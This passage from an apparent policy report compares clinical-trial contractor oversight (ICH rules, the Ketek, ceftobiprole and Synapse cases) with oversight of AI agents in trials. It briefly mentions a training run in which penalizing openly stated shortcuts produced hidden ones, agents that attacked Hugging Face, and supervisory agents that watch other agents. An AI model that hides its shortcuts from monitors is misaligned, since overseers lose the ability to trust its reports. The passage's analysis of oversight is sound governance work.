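
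Vendors have a fair objection to copying the ICH clause word for word. A developer with 100,000 business customers can't host an auditor from each one, as a CRO can when it may have only a few hundred clients. The developer could more realistically accept one thorough audit a year, let customers help set its scope, and make the report available to all of them. Each customer would keep the right to its own agent's logs, to advance notice of model changes, and to an answer when it asks whether the developer has seen a particular failure before.

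## Correcting, replacing and penalizing a failing contractor

The sponsor has to decide what to do about the problems that monitors and auditors find. ICH expects monitoring reports to identify findings that need escalation, and the sponsor to record its decision and the outcome. Each report should also cover unresolved problems from earlier reports, so that a site can't make a complaint go away by ignoring it.

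### From a finding to a dismissal

Under section 3.12 of E6(R3), when an investigator or one of the sponsor's own staff breaks the protocol, GCP or the law, the sponsor should respond in proportion to the breach. A reminder is probably enough for a nurse who once forgot to date a form. If a breach could significantly affect participants or the reliability of the results, the sponsor should look for the root cause, correct the problem, prevent it from recurring and confirm that the remedy worked.

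Suppose the nurse at the Spanish site explains that it keeps missing its monthly liver tests because the laboratory closes at noon and most participants come after work. Retraining the nurse would not solve this problem. The site can correct the lapse by calling participants back for the missing tests, and prevent more by moving the appointments. The sponsor can then confirm that the change worked by checking two months later that the results are arriving.

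For serious noncompliance, the sponsor should also notify the regulator, the ethics committee or both, as local law requires. If an investigator or service provider keeps failing despite attempts to correct the problem, the sponsor should "consider terminating" that party's participation and should limit the effects on participants and data (section 3.12.3).

US law is stricter about failing investigators than about failing CROs. Under section 312.56(b) in the eCFR, a sponsor that discovers a noncompliant investigator must promptly secure compliance, or else stop shipping the investigator the drug, end the investigator's participation and notify the FDA. The section has no matching rule for CROs. A CRO may also be harder to dismiss. A sponsor can close one site of 200 in a week, but a new CRO has to take over the database, the safety reporting and the monitoring of every site while participants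 are still taking the drug.

### Who decides to stop a trial

Section 312.56(d) requires a sponsor to stop a dangerous investigation within five working days of concluding that it should be stopped. Because the limit doesn't run from the first warning sign, a sponsor that is slow to reach that conclusion can still comply. Once it has decided, the sponsor must also notify the FDA, the ethics committees and every investigator who has ever taken part, and account for the remaining stock of the drug.

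An independent data monitoring committee can make that conclusion harder to put off. In many trials, neither the doctors nor the sponsor's team knows which participants are getting the drug. If 12 participants in the blood-pressure trial develop liver damage, the sponsor sees only the total, while the committee can see that 11 were taking the drug and one was taking a placebo. If the two groups are the same size and the drug is harmless, the chance that at least 11 of the 12 would be in the drug group is about 0.3%.

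The committee also has to avoid stopping the trial too early because the drug seems to work. If it looked at the results five times and used the usual 5% threshold each time, an ineffective drug would have about a 14% chance of passing at least once. Committees therefore agree before the trial begins on much stricter thresholds for early looks. Committees normally only make recommendations, and the sponsor decides. But a sponsor that ignores a written recommendation to stop will have trouble explaining why to an inspector.

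### Ketek: a warning that the sponsor didn't act on

In 2001 the drug company Aventis was preparing study 3014, a trial of its antibiotic Ketek with a planned 24,000 patients. It hired the CRO PPD to monitor the sites. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2007) to Sanofi-Aventis, the company formed by a later merger, describes what happened at one of the sites.

Anne Kirkman Campbell, a doctor practicing alone in rural Alabama, had never run an FDA-regulated study. The protocol recommended no more than 50 patients per site. Aventis did not amend it but told PPD by email that sites could enroll up to 500. Kirkman Campbell enrolled 407 patients in three months.

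On their first visit, after 65 patients had joined, PPD's monitors noticed that an employee was filling in the dates on other people's consent forms. By the end of February 2002, they had also found that on many days 10 to 15 or more patients had entered the study seconds apart, often while the office was closed for lunch. The laboratory results were so uniform that they might have come from a single sample. The forms for the first 360 patients listed no adverse events. PPD reported its concerns to Aventis and asked for a conference call.

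Aventis asked a statistician whether chance could explain the matching laboratory results at the Alabama site. The statistician could not settle on a definition of "similar" and instead compared the site with the two others that had enrolled the most patients. One of those looked just as uniform, so the statistician concluded that a systematic pattern in Alabama was unlikely. The FDA pointed out that the comparison site might have had the same problem. The statistician also found that the birth dates lacked the excess of zeros and fives typical of invented dates, but the Alabama site could have used the details of real people who never took part.

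The monitoring plan called for checking 25% of patients against their original records. By early March, PPD and Aventis had checked 49 of the 407, or 12%. Aventis's main remedy was to write more than 125 memos recording the violations. One of its managers conceded that the memos had little training value, because most were written after the last patient had finished. In July 2002, PPD gave up trying to resolve the remaining questions and Aventis sent the results to the FDA. The agency's own inspection that October raised the suspicion of fraud. The FDA inspected eight sites to validate their data and judged the data from four unreliable.

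Monitoring and escalation both worked here, but the process failed when the sponsor had to act. Aventis's own auditor visited in January, when 327 patients had enrolled, and another 80 enrolled afterwards. Better statistics might have helped, but Aventis could have paused enrollment without proving fraud.

Kirkman Campbell was sentenced to 57 months in prison, fined $557,251 and ordered to reimburse Aventis $925,774, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sanofi slammed by FDA over failure to act on Ketek fraud* (2007). The sponsor received a warning letter, which imposed no fine, more than five years after the trial. Patients may also have been harmed. The FDA showed data from study 3014 to its outside advisers, who voted for approval, although its criminal investigators already believed that one trial investigator had falsified data. The agency approved Ketek in 2004, saying that it had relied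 on other evidence, and withdrew two of the three approved uses in 2007 after reports of serious liver damage.

### Ceftobiprole: penalties for both sponsor and contractor

Johnson & Johnson tested ceftobiprole, an antibiotic for complicated skin infections, under a license from the Swiss company Basilea. It reportedly outsourced the final trials to the CRO ICON. A visit to each site before the study was meant to check whether the investigator was suitable. According to PharmaTimes' *FDA warns J&J over ceftobiprole trial violations* (2009), the visitor marked one doctor "not recommended", citing incomplete paperwork, a lack of diligence and unsuitable patients, but the doctor still became an investigator.

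Monitoring was the second safeguard, and here the monitors themselves seem to have failed. In an August 2009 letter to Johnson & Johnson, the FDA criticized monitors for not making sure that a site followed the blinding procedures. *Drug maker bends space-time continuum!* (Center for Health Journalism, 2009) notes that the letter also describes records in which staff gave the same drugs at the same moment to two patients in different places. A simple comparison of the recorded times would have exposed this.

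ICON announced in December 2009 that it, too, had received a letter from the FDA. The rule allowing the agency to cite a CRO for duties that a sponsor had delegated was by then 22 years old, but CenterWatch (2010), a trade publication, called this the first time the agency had done so.

The largest known payment went from the sponsor, Johnson & Johnson, to its business partner, Basilea. In November 2010 a Dutch arbitration tribunal ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $130 million, according to The Pharma Letter's *Basilea awarded $130 million in breach of contract arbitration* (2010). The economist George Chressanthis said in WHYY's *J&J ordered to pay Swiss biotech $130 million* that the sum probably meant little to a $62 billion company, and that the damage to its reputation mattered more. ICON promised heavy spending on quality in 2010 but still expected revenue of $890 million to $940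 million that year, according to Pharmafile.

Patients had to wait longer for the drug. The FDA found the data from many sites unreliable or impossible to verify and recommended two new trials, Pharmaceutical Business Review reported. The EMA also refused approval, although the results suggested that the drug helped. After a new trial, Basilea applied to the FDA again in August 2023, according to Edison Group's *Basilea Pharmaceutica*, and won approval the following April. The delay lasted longer than most drugs' entire clinical development, though nobody can say how much of it better monitoring would have prevented.

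### Synapse Labs: one contractor behind hundreds of medicines

A company that wants to sell a generic drug usually has to run a study showing that the drug releases the same amount of active substance in the body as the original. Many companies hired Synapse Labs, a CRO in Pune, India, to run these studies. Spanish inspectors examined Synapse in November 2020 and November 2022, and their critical findings cast serious doubt on its data, according to EMA's *CHMP List of questions* (2023). In December 2023 an EMA committee recommended suspending almost 400 generic medicines, as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA committee recommends suspension of almost 400 medicines owing to flawed studies* reported.

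Some of the companies asked for a re-examination, which spared one more medicine from suspension. EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024) records that the European Commission made the suspensions binding on 24 May 2024, three and a half years after the first of the two inspections. The other medicines kept their approval only if they had enough evidence from other sources.

Each customer was responsible for overseeing its own study, but it was badly placed to see the whole pattern because it would normally have seen only its own data. The FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024) explains that the agency had analyzed Synapse's data across several companies' applications. Inspections were the safeguard that worked, though they worked slowly.

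The contractor's customers paid for new studies. In the United States, companies whose drugs were already on the market had 30 days to answer a letter from the FDA or risk losing approval. Some patients had to change medicines, although the EMA found no evidence that any of the drugs had harmed people or failed to work. Where a country had no good alternative to a drug, its authorities could postpone the suspension for up to two years, but the company had to supply new data within one year.

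Synapse could no longer use its past work. Given the evidence of falsification, the FDA told Synapse that the firm had provided no scientifically valid reason to trust any of its data.

### When cutting corners pays

Suppose a contractor can save money by skipping checks or inventing data. A firm that cares only about profit will do so if:

saving > probability of detection × loss if detected

As an illustration, let the saving be $200,000, the probability of detection 5% and the loss $10 million, including fines, repeated work and lost customers. The expected loss is 0.05 × $10 million = $500,000, so cheating doesn't pay. It would start to pay if the probability fell below 2% or the loss below $4 million. Small changes can tip the balance:

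| Change to the illustration | Expected loss | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | No |
| Detection falls to 1% | $100,000 | Yes |
| The sponsor acts on only a quarter of what it detects | $125,000 | Yes |
| The firm has only $3 million to lose | $150,000 | Yes |

Ketek belongs in the third row. Better monitoring does not deter anyone if the sponsor does not act on the findings. The fourth row applies to small contractors, which can go bankrupt and leave others to bear the rest of the loss.

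A fixed penalty also deters a firm less once it has cheated many times. If the discovery of any one false study would ruin the firm, each additional one adds less to the risk of ruin. After 18 false studies, a nineteenth raises the total chance of discovery by about 0.05 × 0.95¹⁸, or just under 2 percentage points. This adds slightly less than $200,000 to the expected penalty, so the firm gains by continuing. Penalties should therefore grow with the number of violations.

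Penalties fall mostly on individual investigators. *An FDA Analysis of Inspected Entities After Receiving Official Action Indicated Letters* (Jung, Swann and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,248 FDA inspections from 2010 to 2015. The agency sent 104 letters about serious violations, 95 of them to investigators and seven to sponsors. None of the 75 inspections of CROs led to a letter. Of 90 investigators followed up, 63 no longer ran trials of this kind. The other 27 passed a new inspection without a serious violation, although 11 had lesser ones. The letters may not have caused all 63 departures, because 17 of these investigators had retired or resigned, and many investigators stop after a trial or two anyway.

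A ban only keeps people out of the work it covers. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found in 2009 that an investigator whom the FDA had disqualified from drug trials could still run trials of medical devices. The FDA closed that gap in 2012.

The formula probably describes deliberate fraud better than everyday carelessness. Aventis staff may never have compared a saving with a penalty. They had a trial to finish, a high-enrolling site and an explanation that let them carry on. The FDA rejected the work of two other CROs in 2021 (*Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies*, 2021), and Spanish inspectors still found critical problems at Synapse the next year. Some of the suspect studies may be older than the FDA's warning, though, so they don't prove that it failed to deter Synapse.

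### Penalties that reach someone

None of this can deter an AI agent, which has nothing to lose, so the penalties have to apply to the vendor, the developer or the deployer, depending on who is responsible for the failure.

A vendor can avoid a net loss from careless work even when the total harm is large, if that harm is spread across many customers. Suppose a vendor saves $200,000 by releasing an update without proper tests, and the resulting errors cost 10,000 customers $1,000 each. The total harm is $10 million, as in the illustration above. But few businesses would hire a lawyer over $1,000, and if one in 50 demands its money back, the vendor pays only $200,000. It would break even although everyone knew it hadn't tested the update properly. Contracts can reduce the vendor's payments further, because software vendors commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. A regulator's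 fine or a group lawsuit can hold the vendor responsible for the combined losses, which private complaints seldom do.

Developers can correct a failing model by retraining it, after which it may behave better. This is the equivalent of moving the appointments in Spain. Deterrence gives someone who has not yet done wrong a reason to hold back. Lowering a model's score for bad conduct during training is a form of correction, because it changes how the model will act whether or not the model fears anything. It can directly affect only the conduct that the developer's tests detect. In the Google training run described earlier, penalizing openly mentioned shortcuts led to more unmentioned ones.

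An agent might also do poor work that benefits no one, for example because of an unnoticed flaw in its training. A fine could at most persuade the developer to look harder for such flaws. The deployer still has to check the agent's work, even when no one had a motive to spoil it.

The rest of section 3.12 applies to AI agents more easily than the penalties do. If an agent misfiles a case of liver failure because its safety document is outdated, the deployer can find the cause by replaying the decision, replace the document, and rerun the old test cases to confirm the fix. The deployer should also search for earlier cases that the agent judged with the same document, because those patients may be ill now and correcting the agent won't help them.

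### Halting and replacing an agent

A deployer can halt an agent within seconds by cutting off its access, whereas a sponsor may need months to replace a CRO. A sponsor has five working days, normally a calendar week, to stop a trial, and an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day could take 7,000 more in that time. Automatic limits should therefore pause the agent before anyone investigates. The manager whose budget depends on the agent should not decide whether to restart it, for the same reason that a monitoring committee is independent of the sponsor.

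Halting an agent doesn't undo its earlier actions, such as emailing patient data or making a payment that a bank may be unable to recover. A sudden stop can also cause harm. Some blood-pressure drugs are dangerous to stop abruptly, so a trial needs a plan for taking participants off them. An agent that handles safety reports likewise needs a plan for its unfinished work. If it has opened a case of liver failure but not yet alerted the physician, a sudden halt could leave the case unnoticed.

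In a workable plan for taking an agent out of service, ordinary software keeps a list of open cases outside the agent, a named employee takes over those cases, and enough staff still know how to do the job by hand. The deployer can test the plan by switching the agent off for a day every few months, at a quiet time, and seeing what goes wrong.

A substitute agent has to pass the same tests as the first. It may have the same fault, because different vendors' products can run on the same model. A deployer that wants a real backup should ask which model each product uses. The previous version of the same agent can be a good stopgap if an update introduced the fault.

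The Synapse case is the closest precedent for a fault in a model that thousands of deployers use. European regulators could list the affected medicines because the companies' applications identified who had tested them. A deployer could list its agent's affected decisions only if it had recorded which model version made each one. Without that record, a deployer warned about version 5.1 would not know which of last year's 40,000 reports to read again.

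Regulators also avoided an all-or-nothing choice by postponing some suspensions. If a widely used AI model turned out to misread one laboratory unit, an immediate worldwide shutdown might do more damage than the fault. The developer could warn everyone immediately, block or flag the dangerous use, and give other customers a short deadline to move to a corrected version. Two years would be far too long, because a deployer with a good set of test cases can check a new model in days, whereas a new bioequivalence study takes months to arrange.

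### Reporting AI incidents

A developer can warn its customers only about failures it has heard of. Several laws now require reports of AI incidents, mostly from developers and mostly about severe harm:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (listed uses from December 2027) | Provider, to the national authority | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
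| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours |
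| EU data protection law | The organization responsible for the data, often the deployer | 72 hours after discovering a breach likely to put people at risk |

The AI Act will also require deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it is dangerous, and providers to inform deployers when they correct or withdraw a faulty one. These are the closest AI equivalents of a sponsor's duty to stop a dangerous trial and notify its investigators.

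These rules don't cover most ordinary failures. California's law addresses catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. If the safety-report agent missed one case of liver failure, drug law would require a report on the patient's illness, but that report need not mention the agent. If an agent at a hotel chain canceled 500 bookings by mistake, the chain would normally have no duty to report the error to anyone, and the vendor's other customers might have the same problem.

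The deterrence formula also applies to reporting. Suppose an honest report would cost a developer $300,000 in investigations and lost sales, and the developer sees a 10% chance that a concealed incident would be discovered. Concealment is then cheaper unless discovery would cost more than $3 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so the rest of the deterrent would have to come from the developer's fear for its reputation.

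Lawmakers could raise the penalty for concealment, but they could also make honest reporting less risky. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law. US aviation goes further by protecting pilots who accidentally break a rule. If they report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA, the aviation regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their license for it. The system excludes accidents and crimes, and it collects many reports of near misses that no inspector would have found. A similar arrangement for deployers could start with mistakes like the canceled bookings, which a company has little reason to hide and other customers could learn from.

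## AI agents already working in clinical trials

Some sponsors and CROs already use AI agents, mainly to sort and check trial data. If a CRO buys its agent from a vendor, the sponsor depends on the CRO to supervise software that another company built and may change.

### How far their use has spread

Most recent figures cover AI in general, not agents. The research firm Everest Group surveyed 200 senior decision-makers at drug companies, biotech firms and CROs for Medidata, a clinical trial software company that released the results in May 2026. According to Medidata's *How is AI Being Used in Clinical Trials?* (2026), one-third of the organizations used AI in at least a handful of their trials, and the rest were exploring it or running pilots. Buntz (2026), in *As the dream of the autonomous clinical trial dawns*, adds that 82% of those using AI in trial operations had 18 months' experience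 or less. Some 63% required human oversight, which could mean anything from approving every output to reading a monthly summary.

Other surveys also suggest wide interest in AI but shallow use. In an April 2026 poll of about 300 people at a life sciences conference, 30% of organizations said they had introduced AI throughout the business. Bain's *Clinical Trials Face Persistent Challenges and New Opportunities* reports that 65% of sponsors and CROs are piloting AI tools in trials and 16% are reshaping jobs and workflows around AI.

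Most of the evidence on agents specifically comes from the companies that sell them. Venu Mallarapu of eClinical Solutions told Buntz that an average customer has three to five defined uses for AI in data review and reporting. In most of these uses, the agent drafts or sorts material and a person acts on it. Mallarapu knew of no customer whose agents both processed trial data and made decisions without a person.

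The reported benefits are opinions rather than measurements. In Medidata's *The State of AI In Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), 72.9% of organizations with more than 18 months' experience report better trial timelines and 67.5% report fewer protocol deviations. Since only 18% of users had that much experience, these percentages probably describe a few dozen organizations at most, and early adopters may already have been better run. Everest also asked where AI had done better than expected, and 36.5% of respondents named query resolution, an answer that depends as much on their expectations as on the AI's performance. Applied Clinical Trials' *Setting the Limits of Autonomy with Autonomous Agents for Clinical Research* (2025), written by two executives of the software company Medable, quotes an unnamed drug company executive's forecast that agents could cut development from over a decade to under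 four years.

None of these figures shows whether trial data became more accurate. A sponsor could test this with an experiment like ADAMON, randomly assigning sites to data review with or without an agent.

### One data query, from site to sponsor

A data query is a question to a site about an entry that is missing or inconsistent with the rest. Large trials produce many queries. The average phase 3 protocol collected about 5.96 million data points in 2025, up from 3.56 million in 2020, according to research that Buntz cites from the industry group TransCelerate and the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development.

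Medable's monitoring agent looks for mismatches between databases. Pamela Tenaerts, Medable's chief medical officer, gives the example of a participant who has started a new medicine but has no adverse event recorded in the safety system for that time. The agent reports the mismatch to the monitor, who decides whether to follow it up.

Suppose the CRO in the blood-pressure trial uses an agent that does more of the work:

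1. The agent sees that a participant in Spain has started using a cream for itching. The site has reported no adverse event, so the agent drafts a query.
2. A data manager at the CRO approves the query and the system sends it.
3. The nurse replies, "Itching for two weeks, cream prescribed, not related to trial drug."
4. The agent concludes that the reply explains the cream and proposes closing the query. The data manager, who has 200 more to get through, agrees.

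The query should have stayed open. Sites normally have to report an adverse event whether or not they think the drug caused it, and itching can be an early sign of liver trouble. The nurse had supplied the missing information, but neither the agent nor the data manager acted on it.

| Party | What it normally sees | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The patient, the chart and the query | That an agent wrote the query |
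| CRO | The query, the reply and the agent's proposal | That the vendor has changed the model |
| Vendor | The agent's version and settings, and perhaps its log | What is in the patient's chart |
| Model developer | At most, the text sent to its model | That the text comes from a clinical trial |
| Sponsor | A closed query and how long it took | What the nurse wrote, or that an agent read it |

This mistake would probably improve the sponsor's performance figures, because it shortens the average time to close a query. If that time falls from ten days to one, the CRO looks more efficient. Sponsors should therefore read a sample of closed queries in full as well as track how quickly queries are closed.

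Mallarapu says that eClinical's system logs what triggered the agent, for whom it acted, which data and which version of the agent it used, what it produced, and what the person decided and why. An auditor with that log could reconstruct the mistake in minutes. But the sponsor's contract is with the CRO, so the sponsor can count on seeing the vendor's log only if the CRO's contract with the vendor allows it. *From CRO Management To Networked Governance* (Anbil and Anbil, 2026) warns that with several layers of contractors, there may be no single party that sees the whole risk in time to intervene.

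The agent also can't simply add the itching to the database. Under section 3.16.1(i) of ICH E6(R3), sponsors shouldn't change data an investigator entered unless the change is justified and documented and the investigator agreed to it in advance. Under section 4.2.4, each correction should be attributed to the "person or computerised system" that made it. An agent's name could therefore appear in the audit trail, but an inspector couldn't tell from that name alone which employee had approved the change.

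Faster queries can also move work to the sites. If an agent can send questions with almost no effort, and a nurse gets ten more a day that each take six minutes to answer, the site loses an hour of the nurse's time every day. Tenaerts compares this to pushing on a balloon, which bulges somewhere else. Collecting less data would help both sides. The Tufts researchers classed nearly a third of phase 3 procedures and their data as non-core or non-essential, but they also suggested that AI's processing power may be weakening the incentive to cut them.

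### Is the agent a contractor or a computer system?

ICH has one set of rules for service providers, in section 3.6, and another for computerized systems, in section 4.3. A service provider is a person or an organization, so the vendor is a service provider and the agent is a computerized system. But the query agent does work that used to require an employee's judgment, and the two sets of rules would catch different failures:

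| Issue | Service-provider rules | Computerized-system rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work starts | The sponsor judges whether the provider can do it | The sponsor ensures that someone has validated the system for its purpose, including this trial's settings and its links to other systems |
| Changes | The parties update their agreement if the transferred activities change significantly | Someone tests each change in proportion to its risk |
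| Access | The provider opens its source records and facilities to auditors and inspectors | Each user gets only the permissions the job requires, and loses them when the job ends |
| Failure | The provider reports incidents that might affect safety or results | A backup procedure protects essential data, and staff review defects for patterns |
| Poor judgment | The sponsor oversees important work and can dismiss the provider | Validation covers only the requirements someone has written down |

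A new model version could go unnoticed under the service-provider rules. The CRO's task is still to handle queries, so the agreement needs no update, even if the agent now interprets nurses' replies differently. Change control would cover the new version, provided the vendor announces it.

Validation has the opposite weakness. It means showing that a system meets set requirements for completeness, accuracy and reliability. This is straightforward for software that converts laboratory units, because each conversion has one right answer. For the query agent, someone must first define a good decision, for example that any symptom in a reply must lead to a further question. If nobody thinks of that rule, the agent can pass every test and still close the query about the itching. ICH also expects sponsors to use people qualified for their work, such as physicians and data managers. Section 4.3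 has no direct equivalent for a system that reads medical text, so a physician should help write the test cases and judge the results.

The agent's confidence needs validating too. eClinical has agents that convert trial data into a standard format and display their confidence in each conversion, which people use to decide how long to spend checking it. Suppose the query agent marks 900 of its 1,000 proposals as high-confidence, and the data manager checks one in 20 of those. If 2% of the 900 are wrong, the data manager will see about one of the 18 mistakes. The CRO should know that error rate before it uses the agent's confidence to decide what people read.

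ICH makes sponsors and investigators responsible for validating systems, even those that others developed. A sponsor can therefore be responsible for validating an agent that it didn't buy, from a vendor it has no contract with. In practice the CRO would do the testing, and the sponsor should see the records before the agent starts. ICH also expects sponsors to keep a list of the important systems they deploy, with each system's use, validation status and the person responsible for it. Adding the CRO's agents to that list would at least ensure that the sponsor knows about them.

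Under section 4.3.5 of the software rules, an update that follows from a protocol amendment should go live at a site only after that site has all the approvals it needs. If a site in Ohio gets its approvals in March and one in Spain gets them in May, the agent needs two sets of instructions for those two months, because a single set would apply the wrong protocol at one of the sites.

A sponsor should apply the rules for providers to the vendor and the rules for systems to the agent. Even together, these rules leave the individual judgments to whoever approves the agent's proposals.

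### What regulators have said

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a nonbinding draft about AI that produces information on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It recommends that sponsors follow seven steps: define the question the model will help answer, define the model's exact role (its "context of use"), assess the risk, plan how to test whether the model is credible in that role, carry out the plan, document the results, and decide whether the model is good enough. A query agent would need more evidence if it closed queries by itself than if it only suggested closing them.

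The draft doesn't cover AI that only makes operations more efficient, such as by managing internal workflows, as long as it doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. A query agent only makes operations more efficient when it reminds a site about a missing page, but it can affect safety when it closes a query about a symptom. The FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure to ask early.

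The guidance is still a draft, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* and IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a software company's review updated in October. On 14 January 2026, the FDA (2026) and the EMA jointly released ten general principles for using AI to generate evidence at every stage of a drug's life. Neither agency seems to have issued rules specifically for agents that help run trials.

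The FDA has come closest to addressing autonomy in an August discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a framework with two axes, how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A query agent usually isn't a medical device, so the FDA's paper wouldn't apply to it, but the two axes would suit it well. An agent that files documents on its own is high on independence and usually low on potential harm, while one that closes safety queries on its own is high on both.

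The FDA's drug center plans to supplement its guidance on software assurance to cover AI-based systems in clinical investigations, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026). This suggests that the agency will treat agents as software rather than as contractors. The center doesn't have to follow this plan, though, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes uncertainty about the agency's AI plans after its commissioner and chief AI officer left. Readers may need to search for "super intelligence" to find new guidance, because federal agencies now use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order (FDA, 2026). Outside government, a task force of the MRCT Center, a clinical trials research center, and the company WCG Clinical has been working since February on who should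 be responsible for AI in running trials and how to monitor it, according to MRCT Center's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Clinical Research*.

### How much an agent should do alone

In January 2026 the Duke Clinical Research Institute, an academic research organization, brought together regulators, sponsors, CROs, technology companies and patient groups. Its summary of the meeting, *AI in Clinical Development*, sorts uses of AI into three tiers. Drafting documents and routing work are low-risk and need only light checks. Uses that inform a trial's operations or analysis need validation focused on whatever is critical to quality. Uses that directly affect outcome measurements, causal conclusions or decisions that patients face need rigorous testing, including clinical testing. Participants said that failing to separate these tiers had led to excessive validation and endless pilots, particularly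 of low-risk tools.

The brief classifies agents that coordinate routine workflows as low-risk, which seems too general. The same query agent might ask about a participant's height and about a missing blood-pressure reading, when blood pressure is the trial's main outcome. It makes more sense to assign a risk tier to each query than to the agent. A query could still be put in the wrong tier, because the one about the itching began as a routine question about a skin cream.

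Vendors generally want people to keep the important decisions. Mallarapu's rule is that the "agent proposes and human disposes", so the agent takes no action until a person approves it. The Medable executives writing in Applied Clinical Trials would require human review of every serious adverse event report, regulatory submission and protocol amendment, but would let an agent upload documents with almost no supervision. They are cautious mainly because an agent could repeat an error across thousands of processes in milliseconds. Promising human control is good practice, but it also helps these companies sell to cautious customers.

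The Duke brief argues that people can't review every AI output at scale, but that may not rule out Mallarapu's approach if they only have to approve queries. At two minutes each, checking 5.96 million data points would take about 200,000 hours. If 1% of them led to a query, approving the queries would take about 2,000 hours, or one person's working year. A large trial can staff that, but keeping the reviewer attentive is harder.

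Among other measures, the brief suggests supervisory agents that would watch the main agent's output for declining quality and call in a person when it crossed a set threshold. The brief acknowledges that these agents could make the whole system more complex and fragile, and that they need research of their own. Buntz describes a discouraging example from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers used AI agents to analyze about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from an incident in which other agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The analysis agents wrote well over 1,000 pages but often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR still considered the work impossible to do by hand in the time available.

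A supervisory agent in a trial could have a much narrower job, such as reading only the replies to queries that are about to close and flagging any that mention a symptom. Such an agent would probably have caught the itching, and a sponsor could test it on old queries before relying on it.

The drug company executive quoted in the Medable paper would keep a person involved in key safety activities "for the foreseeable future" but make other administrative tasks fully autonomous. This is reasonable where ordinary software can check the result and someone can easily reverse a mistake. But a task can look administrative and still affect safety. If an agent files last year's consent form in a site's folder, participants may sign a form that leaves out a newly discovered risk. The FDA's test of whether the work could affect patient safety or the reliability of the results is a better guide than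 whether a task is called administrative. The sponsor should apply that test itself, because a CRO working for a fixed price saves money whenever it can classify a task as administrative and leave it to an agent.
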